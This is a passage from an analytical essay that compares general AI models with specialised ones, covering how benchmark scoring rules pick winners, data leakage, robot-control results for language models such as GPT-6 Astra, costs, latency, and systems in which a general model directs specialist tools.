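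A generalist might beat a specialist without having learned anything from other tasks, because it is larger, has seen more examples of that task, or faces a weak specialist on an obscure problem. It might also learn a great deal from other tasks and still lose, because the specialist trained on the benchmark's own training data and the generalist did not. Fei acknowledges that this comparison is unfair but considers it necessary. A better specialist can also lower a generalist's Level 3 score without any change to the generalist, so scores depend on when the test takes place.

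On this measure, Fei found the strongest synergy between images and video, and no modality that substantially improved language. Similarly, adding other modalities brought no measurable gain on text in Qwen's matched comparison. But General-Bench by itself shows only that generalists seldom beat language specialists, which could have causes other than a lack of synergy.

### Sound, video and action

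Newer benchmarks add outputs and actions that earlier ones left out. *Modality Maturity Index* (2026) introduces a test for "omni" models, which handle many modalities, and points out that most existing tests accept only text as an answer. OmniBench, for example, gives a model images and sound together but scores a written reply. A model that produces only text can therefore look very general on these tests. Tests of generation have dealt almost entirely with images.

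*Benchmarking the Generality of Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025) tests models on answering questions about images, using software tools, and controlling robots and game characters. Robot models handled objects well in situations like those in their training, but were much less capable elsewhere. GPT-5, the strongest general model in the test, struggled with cooperative games, questions about 3D space, and calling software functions during a conversation. Models have improved greatly since then, so they may no longer have these weaknesses.

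*Hard Vision, Easy Vision* (Rasheed, Kurpath and colleagues, 2026) is the broadest recent comparison in vision. It tests six leading general systems on 55 benchmarks covering 34 abilities, including video segmentation and robot navigation but not sound. It compares the systems with humans and other models where possible, and does not combine its results into a single total.

### How the scoring rule picks the winner

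Adding up Rasheed and colleagues' scores would be hard to justify because the units differ. They measure image restoration in decibels, image editing with a score of about 4 or 5, depth by its error, and most other abilities as percentages. The best general system trailed the reference by 13.0 decibels on restoration and by 21.9 on visual recognition. These gaps can't be compared directly because decibels are logarithmic, and a difference of 13 means about 20 times the squared error.

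Even when every score is on the same scale, the ranking of models can depend on the rule used to combine scores. Suppose specialists score 90% on each of two tasks, while one generalist scores 89% on both and another scores 96% and 80%. The first generalist ranks higher by average score (89% versus 88%), but the second ranks higher by the number of tasks on which it beats the specialist (one versus zero).

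| Rule | Even model (89%, 89%) | Uneven model (96%, 80%) |
|---|---|---|
| Average accuracy | 89 | 88 |
| Visual Decathlon points, with a cut-off at 20% error | 405 | 640 |
| Average that counts only wins over specialists | 0 | 48 |
| Harmonic mean | 89 | 87.3 |
| Worst result | 89 | 80 |

The two rules that favour the uneven model are close to those of the Visual Decathlon and Level 3 of General-Bench. The right rule depends on the purpose. Someone who wants one model to replace two specialists needs to know its worst result, while someone looking for signs of transfer may care more about the 96%. But counting a near miss as zero can hide evidence of transfer, because a small generalist that almost equals a much larger specialist may have benefited greatly from other tasks.

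Averages can also hide failures that would matter to users. On Rasheed and colleagues' six measures covering medical, microscopic and satellite images, GPT-6 Astra averaged about 53. Its scores ranged from 86.0 for understanding medical images to 23.8 for microscopy and pathology, where the reference model scored 57.1 and humans scored 82.0. The average would lead a pathologist to overestimate the model and a radiologist to underestimate it.

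### Why beating a specialist does not prove transfer

Rasheed and colleagues give a reference model for 23 abilities, and GPT-6 Astra outscored it on 15 of them. General-Level's rule would count all 15 as evidence of synergy. But some of the reference models are earlier general systems, so beating them may only show that general systems have improved. Even when the reference model is a specialist, the higher score could come from size or data rather than from learning from other domains.

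The same problem is more pronounced in biology. *Intern-S1-Pro* (2026) compares a very large general model for science with Biology-Instruction, a specialist trained on the same core biological data. The general model scored 78.14 on a test about fluorescent proteins, against the specialist's 2.57, and 72.70 on a test about enzyme function, against 19.79. The paper concludes that general and specialised abilities reinforce each other. That may be true, but the general model was also much larger, and its developers had rewritten the biological data in more fluent language. The specialist's score of 2.57 also suggests that it had barely learned the fluorescent protein task, so almost any competent model would have beaten it there.

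*OFASys* (2022) makes a closer comparison, between 15 specialists with 186 million weights each and a generalist from the same family with 270 million. The generalist is larger than any one specialist but has only a tenth of their combined weights. A mixture-of-experts version with 455 million weights did much better on visual tasks than the smaller generalist. If the smaller generalist lost to a specialist, its size could therefore have been the cause, and testing only one joint model wouldn't reveal this.

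Another weakness is that test material can end up in training data. The Visual Decathlon prevented this in principle by forbidding external data, but that rule also excludes current models trained on much of the web. General-Bench withholds the answers to its ranked tests and, according to Okonkwo, limits each user to two submissions in 24 hours and four in a week. These precautions make it harder to guess the answers by trial and error, but they don't help if the same questions and answers are already available elsewhere.

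Test data that leaks into training data probably favours generalists, because developers train generalists on the largest and least carefully checked collections. Memorised answers across many tasks would look like broad ability, and at Level 3 they would count as synergy. Specialists often train on examples collected and labelled in the same way as the test, so they can gain an advantage by learning quirks of the dataset that are no use outside it. Their lead over a generalist may then disappear on data from another hospital or camera.

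### What a decisive benchmark would need

To settle the strong form of the weights claim, a benchmark would have to supply training data as well as tests. For each domain, researchers would train a specialist on exactly the data from that domain that the joint model sees. Both models would use the same architecture, and each would need its own search for good training settings. UniG2U-Bench partly met this standard by comparing unified models with their predecessors where possible, but their training data still differed.

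Researchers should train the joint model at two sizes, one equal to a single specialist and one with as many weights as all the specialists combined, to test whether the domains compete for capacity. They would also leave out one domain at a time to find the source of any benefit. If speech gets worse without text but not without images, the benefit to speech came from text.

The experiment with plain coloured images suggests that extra data can change how training proceeds without teaching the network anything about the world. So some runs should replace another domain's data with meaningless data of the same length. To test the system claim, the benchmark would also need a pipeline of the specialists with a router, and tasks that require several modalities at once.

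A benchmark should use questions that people wrote after the training data were fixed and kept private until scoring. Each domain needs enough examples to detect a small difference, and its result should be reported with the variation between repeated runs. A total can be added for convenience if the rule for combining the results was chosen before anyone saw them.

Such a benchmark would be expensive. With seven domains, each round needs 16 training runs: seven specialists, two joint models and seven models that each leave out one domain. Three model sizes and three repeats bring the total to 144, not counting any search for training settings or runs with meaningless data. That is feasible for models with a few hundred million weights, but not for the largest ones. For those, researchers would have to extrapolate from how the gap between joint and separate training changes with size, or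 persuade a developer to run a few of the comparisons at full scale.

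## General models compared with specialised ones in practice

Hospitals, call centres and factories choose among finished models that differ in size, training data and price. Because of these differences, comparing the models reveals little about why one does better, but it shows whether a general model can replace a specialised one and what the replacement costs. The most detailed recent evidence comes from robot control, where general language models overtook purpose-built systems in some rankings in late 2026. Comparisons in other fields are older or less direct.

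### Forecasts, genomes and satellite images

A foundation model is a large network that developers pretrain on broad data and then adapt to many tasks. Some cover a single field. *Specialized Foundation Models Struggle to Beat Supervised Baselines* (2024) compared such models for genomics, satellite images and time series with simpler models trained only on the labelled data for each task. The foundation models had not overtaken well-tuned supervised learning in any of the three fields.

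The tuning was often slight. Foundation models for satellite images beat standard convolutional networks, but the convolutional networks matched them once the width and spacing of their filters were adjusted. A filter that reads three neighbouring pixels covers a width of three pixels. If it reads every fourth pixel instead, it covers nine with the same number of weights.

For time series, the winner was a method much older than deep learning. An autoregressive model predicts the next value as a weighted sum of the previous p values:

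x_t = c + a₁x_{t−1} + a₂x_{t−2} + … + a_p x_{t−p}

Suppose x is the hourly demand for electricity. With p = 24, the model uses only the last day of data, so it has to predict Monday morning from Sunday. With p = 168, it can also use the previous Monday, and it still has only 169 numbers to fit. The study used a large p and fitted the model on a graphics processor. The model forecast better than every open-source foundation model in the comparison, and the whole procedure ran 3.5 times faster than fine-tuning any of them once.

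Pretraining should help most when labels are scarce, but even then only one foundation model beat the supervised baselines in satellite imaging, one in time series and two in genomics. The supervised models also needed much less compute, with one exception in genomics.

These results support simple specialist models, but they also count against specialised pretraining. The pretrained models that lost each covered one field, so the study can't show whether a model trained across many fields would have lost too. Pretraining has since done better on a related kind of problem, where the fixed-weight model in *Fusion Anything* roughly matched methods trained separately on each dataset.

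### Speech, medicine and proteins

Qwen reports state-of-the-art results for the largest Qwen3.5-Omni across 215 audio and audio-visual tests and subtasks, many of which are the same task in different languages. The model beat the rival Qwen names, Gemini 3.1 Pro, at recognition, translation and dialogue. Gemini is also a general model, so the comparison doesn't show whether general models can replace dedicated speech recognisers.

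Qwen3.5-Omni also depends on a specialised audio encoder and on transcripts from a specialised speech recognition model. The encoder converts sound into a spectrogram with 100 columns per second, then reduces this 16-fold to 6.25 tokens per second. At that rate, ten hours of speech become 225,000 tokens, which fit into the model's context window of about 256,000. If each of the 16,000 audio samples in a second were a token, the same window would hold only 16 seconds. Qwen trained the encoder on 40 million hours of audio paired with transcripts from Qwen3-ASR, its speech recognition model.

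In Rasheed and colleagues' tests, GPT-6 Astra did well on most medical images but scored less than half as high as the reference model on microscopy and pathology. Image size may be part of the problem. A scanned tissue slide can measure 100,000 pixels on each side, or about 39 million patches of 16×16 pixels, which is far too many for one context window. Pathology software can examine the slide piece by piece, while a general model usually has to work from a shrunken copy or a few crops. However, slide size wouldn't explain failures on small images, and a general model could learn to request the crops it needs.

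Predicting a protein's structure requires an unusual kind of output, a position in space for every atom. The large general model in *Intern-S1-Pro* beat a specialised biology model on fluorescence and enzyme function, but neither task tested structure prediction. The result is no reason to replace a dedicated structure predictor such as AlphaFold.

### General language models as robot controllers

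In robotics, a policy is the system that chooses a robot's next action based on data from its cameras and other sensors. Most recent policies are neural networks trained on demonstrations, in which a person guides the robot through a task. Few are entirely specialised. Many start from a model already trained on images and text, and add a part that produces movements.

In *An Unexpected Robot Policy*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested whether a language model could control robot arms without being trained for the test. At each step, GPT-6 Astra received three camera images and the position of the arms, and replied with a target position for one or both hands. Conventional software with no learned components converted the target into joint movements. The model had no built-in "pick" or "place" commands. It attempted all 42 tasks in RoboDojo, a simulated benchmark, 50 times each, and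 the researchers compared it with 40 published policies.

Astra succeeded in 22.5% of attempts, the highest rate, compared with 19.3% for DM0.5, the best of the trained policies. The table shows success rates by task group. Its last column shows the highest score in each group among the nine leading policies.

| Group of tasks | GPT-6 Astra | DM0.5 | Best leading policy in each group |
|---|---|---|---|
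| Generalisation | 30.5% | 11.0% | 17.0% |
| Precision | 4.0% | 16.8% | 20.4% |
| Long sequences of steps | 8.3% | 19.5% | 32.3% |
| Memory | 38.7% | 47.4% | 47.4% |
| Open-ended | 31.0% | 2.1% | 4.3% |
| Average | 22.5% | 19.3% | 24.3% |

Astra's lead depends on the open-ended tasks. Without them, Astra would average 20.4% and DM0.5 would average 23.7%. Unlike the policies, Astra also had a written description of each task and of how the benchmark scores it. That text could account for a lead of three points, but not for most of Astra's success, because GPT-5.5 had the same text and controls and succeeded in 0.9% of attempts.

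The division is sharper on individual tasks. Astra solved equations by arranging objects in 40% of attempts, while DM0.5, the best policy on that task, never did. Astra never succeeded at noughts and crosses, though it very probably knows the rules, while a trained policy succeeded in 58.7% of attempts. In a tile game, Zhang and colleagues recorded Astra choosing the correct tile, but it completed none of its 50 attempts, while the best policy completed 90%. When building a tower, Astra knocked over the blocks it had already placed while reaching for the next one.

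Results on a second benchmark, RoboColiseum, are much the same. In *Frontier LLMs Enter the World of Robotics*, Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026) connected four general models to it through one set of controls. The benchmark's scores include credit for finishing part of a task.

| Track | Best trained policy listed | Best general model |
|---|---|---|
| Following instructions | 89.6 (Paimon) | 99.4 (GPT-6 Astra) |
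| Spatial reasoning | 74.4 (HiDream-O1-Embodied) | 82.5 (Claude Opus 5.5) |
| Manipulation | 66.1 (Paimon) | 46.7 (Claude Opus 5.5) |
| Robustness to changes | 86.5 (Paimon) | 80.4 (GPT-6 Astra) |
| Overall | 77.5 (Paimon) | 76.3 (Claude Opus 5.5) |

All four general models scored lower than every listed policy on manipulation. Huang and colleagues attribute most of the failures to a poor understanding of how objects can be handled. The models stacked blocks well, scoring between 67 and 100, but scored zero at stacking bowls, mainly because they kept trying to grab the rim and ran out of steps. Explicit advice on how to grip a pot improved their handling of it, so verbal instructions can supply some of the knowledge they lack.

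Trained policies also benefit more from demonstrations. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, one demonstration made Astra slightly worse on average across 340 matched attempts. *VICTR* (2026) describes a pilot study on a two-armed robot in which demonstrations helped Astra less than they helped π0.5, a widely used trained policy. Astra always identified the right objects and moved purposefully towards the goal, but the robot-specific policies were better at physical execution. The researchers who ran the pilot suggest that Astra might benefit more from a record of its own attempts, marked as successes or failures, than from a demonstration.

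### The newest models and a humanoid body

These results go out of date quickly. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November 2026, two months after the RoboDojo comparison. 量子位's *GPT-6.2 Astra再次暴击具身模型* (2026), a Chinese news report, puts its success rate on Ember-0 at 41.2%, up from 19.6% for GPT-6 Astra. In Ember-0, a test by the robotics company XDOF, a real two-armed robot attempts 16 tasks 30 times each. The new model tied a knot and unfolded a T-shirt, which every earlier model had failed to do in 143 valid attempts.

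In *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?*, the testing firm Artificial Analysis (2026) had models control a simulated Unitree G1, a humanoid with 29 joints and three-fingered hands. For each of ten tasks, a model had five practice episodes and could keep the notes and code it wrote. It then faced ten new scenes with different rooms, lighting and details. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 61 of its 100 test episodes, ahead of Claude Fable 5.2 with 43 and GPT-6.2 Sol with 41.

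The average combines near-perfect results on some tasks with near-total failure on others. GPT-6.2 Astra was perfect at playing a toy piano, adding on an abacus and fitting a part onto a cart delivered by a conveyor. In 90 episodes across all the models, only five dishes ended up in the dishwasher rack, and no model finished with any laundry in the washing machine. Cloth bends and dishes have to fit between prongs, so a model can't do either task just by working out the right position and moving there.

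The 61% result compares Astra with other language models, not with a policy trained for these tasks. The nearest comparison with specialists on a humanoid comes from Galbot's *Systematically Exploring the Capabilities of GPT-6 Astra as Embodied Policies* (2026). The older Astra beat the baseline methods on 13 of 30 HumanoidBench tasks, with a pretrained controller managing the robot's body.

Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) combines results from many robot benchmarks into one index. By 23 November, language models held the top two places, ahead of every dedicated robot architecture. Performance on precision tasks, which had shown no measurable progress in the year to August, improved sharply in the next three months. But on the hardest tasks with real robots, the best language model completed only one in ten.

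Playground's figures also leave it unclear how general these models are. Language models control robots largely by writing code, so their robot scores should follow their coding scores, and across 21 models they mostly do. GPT-6.2 Astra, however, scores 382 points higher than its coding scores predict. Every 400 points in this index multiplies a model's odds of outscoring a rival by ten, so the extra 382 points multiply them by about nine. Playground believes that developers have begun to train their models specifically on robot control, though it says public results can't confirm this.

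If Playground is right, the success is still good evidence for the weak form of the weights claim, because the same weights are used to write essays and tie knots. It is much weaker evidence that learning to write essays helped the model tie knots. Showing that would require a comparison with a model trained only on the same robot data, and no developer has published one at this scale.

### What developers build

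Developers have not settled on either general or specialised models. Reka trained Rho-1, a single network for text, images, video and robot actions, from scratch. It argues that a system not divided into separate components can improve as a whole during training. Rho-1 needs only eight passes to turn noise into a picture, which matters because diffusion is slow. Reka supports its case more with the model's design and demonstrations than with comparisons against specialised models, and it calls the release a research preview.

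Google offers a general model, Gemini Omni, and still lists separate models for video, music and interactive worlds. This could mean that the specialised models are better, but it could equally mean that they are cheaper to run, since a music model doesn't need the weights that answer legal questions.

A specialised model can also be built from a general one. *FLUX 3 Action* (Black Forest Labs, 2026) presents a robot model with seven billion weights, adapted from a general network for video, images and sound to predict both the robot's next actions and what the cameras would see. The company says the model set a record on the RoboLab-120 leaderboard with less than half the weights of the previous best open model and ran up to 3.95 times faster.

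FLUX 3 Action is a specialised model derived from a general one. Videos are far more plentiful than recordings of robots at work, so pretraining on video gives the network much more to learn from. If its advantage comes from this pretraining, that supports shared learning across modalities but counts against releasing one model for everything. This explanation is plausible but untested, because the announcement doesn't separate the effect of pretraining from that of the architecture.

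### Costs on each side

A general model costs more per use and a specialist costs more to set up. Let F be the price of building the specialist, including its data, and let s and g be the costs of one task with the specialist and the general model. The specialist becomes cheaper after

n = F / (g − s)

tasks. In Toropov (2026), in *Modern LLMs as robot control policies*, a test at the data company Toloka, running GPT-6 Astra on a two-armed robot cost about $5 per episode. Suppose a trained policy would cost $50,000 to build and five cents per episode to run. It pays for itself after about 10,100 episodes. A warehouse robot that moves 1,000 items a day gets there in ten days, while a laboratory that needs 20 unusual movements a week would take almost ten years.

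Failures further raise the cost of each completed task. If failed attempts cost as much as successful ones, the cost of a completed task is the cost of an attempt divided by the success rate. On the hardest real-robot tasks in its index, Playground puts the best language model at about $115 and 30 minutes per completed task. With one success in ten attempts, each attempt costs about $11.50 and takes three minutes. Playground projects that another year of progress at the autumn's pace would cut the cost per completed task to about $12, because the model would rarely fail. This projection extends a trend of less than three months by another twelve months. At the slower pace of the past two years, the model would complete only about a quarter of these tasks by then.

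Time is a harder constraint than money for a moving robot. Galbot's 30-second run of humanoid walking took 250 calls to Astra, which averaged 39.86 seconds each, for a total wait of 2 hours and 46 minutes. The simulated physics was paused during each call, but a real robot can't pause in mid-stride. To keep up with a real robot, the model would have to answer in 0.12 seconds, about 330 times faster. *Robot-Use Agents*, an essay on connecting language models to robots, adds that internet delays come on top of the model's processing time, and that this way of controlling a robot may be less reliable than established systems where safety is at stake.

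General models aren't inherently slow. With one user at a time, the large version of Qwen3.5-Omni can start speaking 435 milliseconds after receiving audio, and the smaller version after 235. With eight users at once, the delays rise to 955 and 352 milliseconds. These are theoretical latencies on Qwen's own systems, but they are short enough for conversation. Astra is slow partly because it reasons at length before each movement, which also helps it work out what an unfamiliar instruction means.

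A general model is easier to maintain when the task changes, because the user of a language model can rewrite the instruction, whereas the owner of a trained policy has to collect new demonstrations. The language model also improves without any work by the user, as XDOF's results show. But a replacement can behave differently in ways that don't show up in an average score. When Huang and colleagues degraded the camera images, GPT-6.1 Sol's score for following instructions fell by 77 points and GPT-6 Astra's fell by 32. A factory that swapped one for the other to save money might not notice the difference until a camera lens got dirty. A specialised model with downloadable weights changes only when its owner decides to change it.

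Access to data can determine which kind of model an organisation can use, whichever performs better. A robotics start-up with no demonstrations can't train its own policy, so a general model is its only quick option. A hospital may have plenty of labelled scans but no permission to send them to an outside company, in which case it can run a small specialised model on its own computers.

### Where specialists still lead

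Specialised models might keep their remaining leads where the data have an unusual format, the answer has to respect exact physical structure, or budgets are tight.

Unusual data formats only partly explain where specialised models do well. Pathology fits this explanation, as do satellite images and genomes, where small supervised models remained competitive. Robot control doesn't fit, because Astra produced usable gripper coordinates, which look very little like prose, for a robot body that, according to *VICTR*, it had never trained on. A format seems to be an obstacle mainly when the general model can't take in the data at a useful resolution, or when nothing in its training resembles them. Time series are a separate case because they are just lists of numbers, and the foundation models lost there to models that used a longer stretch of past data.

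Difficulty with exact physical structure fits the robot results of September and October 2026 well. Astra's success rate on RoboDojo's precision tasks was a fifth of the best policy's, and all the general models trailed on manipulation. But the newest models have fitted parts onto carts and tied knots, and nothing so far suggests that the weakness is permanent. Zhang and colleagues also caution that their tests can't distinguish ignorance of physics from poor vision or clumsy controls. A model that receives a still image every few seconds would struggle to catch a moving object even if it understood the motion.

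In every case, the specialised model is better suited to tight limits on cost and time. The autoregressive forecaster was cheaper as well as better, FLUX 3 Action is advertised as fast, and no language model in these tests could balance a walking robot in real time. This advantage in cost and speed is also the least likely to disappear soon. Cheaper general models don't by themselves close the gap, because developers can usually use the same advances to make specialised models cheaper too.

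The robot results suggest a fourth explanation, familiarity with the task. Trained policies did best on tasks with a fixed routine, such as building a tower, and worst when the instruction changed what counted as success. On RoboDojo's task of sorting objects by a spoken-style description, Astra succeeded 30% of the time and no trained policy reached 1%. A specialist that has practised one movement hundreds of times is poorly prepared for a different request. How often the task changes may therefore be a better guide than its field when choosing between a general model and a specialised one.

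### General models that use specialist tools

One way to combine a language model's understanding of requests with a trained policy's steadier control is to have the model direct the policy. Before Astra's release, Anthropic's red team, which tests the company's models for dangerous abilities, found that models mostly failed when they had to control a robot's joints directly. The same models could complete real navigation and manipulation tasks when they supervised a pretrained controller or had simple tools for finding their orientation.

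RoboDojo's results suggest how much could be gained by choosing between policies. Using the best of the nine leading policies for each group of tasks would give an average success rate of 24.3%, slightly above Astra's. Adding Astra to the choice, and using it for generalisation and open-ended tasks, would raise the average to 32.3%. This estimate is optimistic because it relies on picking the best policy for each group after seeing the results. However, it allows switching only between groups of tasks, and a good supervisor could gain more by switching between single tasks or even partway through one.

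Galbot tried the last of these. Astra corrected the choice of target and moved the arm into a good starting position, and π0.5 then performed the movement. Together they succeeded in 48% of attempts on a selection of RoboDojo tasks, which can't be compared with Astra's 22.5% on the full set. A combination of the two kinds of control also succeeded in five of ten trials with a many-fingered hand, while Astra had difficulty coordinating the fingers when it controlled them directly.

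Tools help a model only if they suit the task. Toropov gave Astra a menu of ready-made movements with written descriptions, and it succeeded in 25% of attempts at a simple test. When Astra controlled the arm directly, it succeeded in 90% of attempts at a harder test, compared with 30% for conventional robot software. Although the tests differed, the results favour direct control. A menu limits the model to movements its designer foresaw. It also hides the details of each movement from the model, which is another form of the handoff problem.

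Some designs avoid written commands for this reason. Zhang and colleagues describe Helix, in which a slow vision-language model passes a list of numbers to a fast policy that updates the robot's movements 200 times a second. This gives the slow model time to interpret a request while the fast policy keeps the robot steady.

A language model that calls a robot policy or AlphaFold supports only the system claim, as does one that calls a chess engine, because a separate program does the specialised work. Which network produced the answer may not matter to a user who needs a protein's shape, provided that the language model calls AlphaFold when its own guess isn't good enough.
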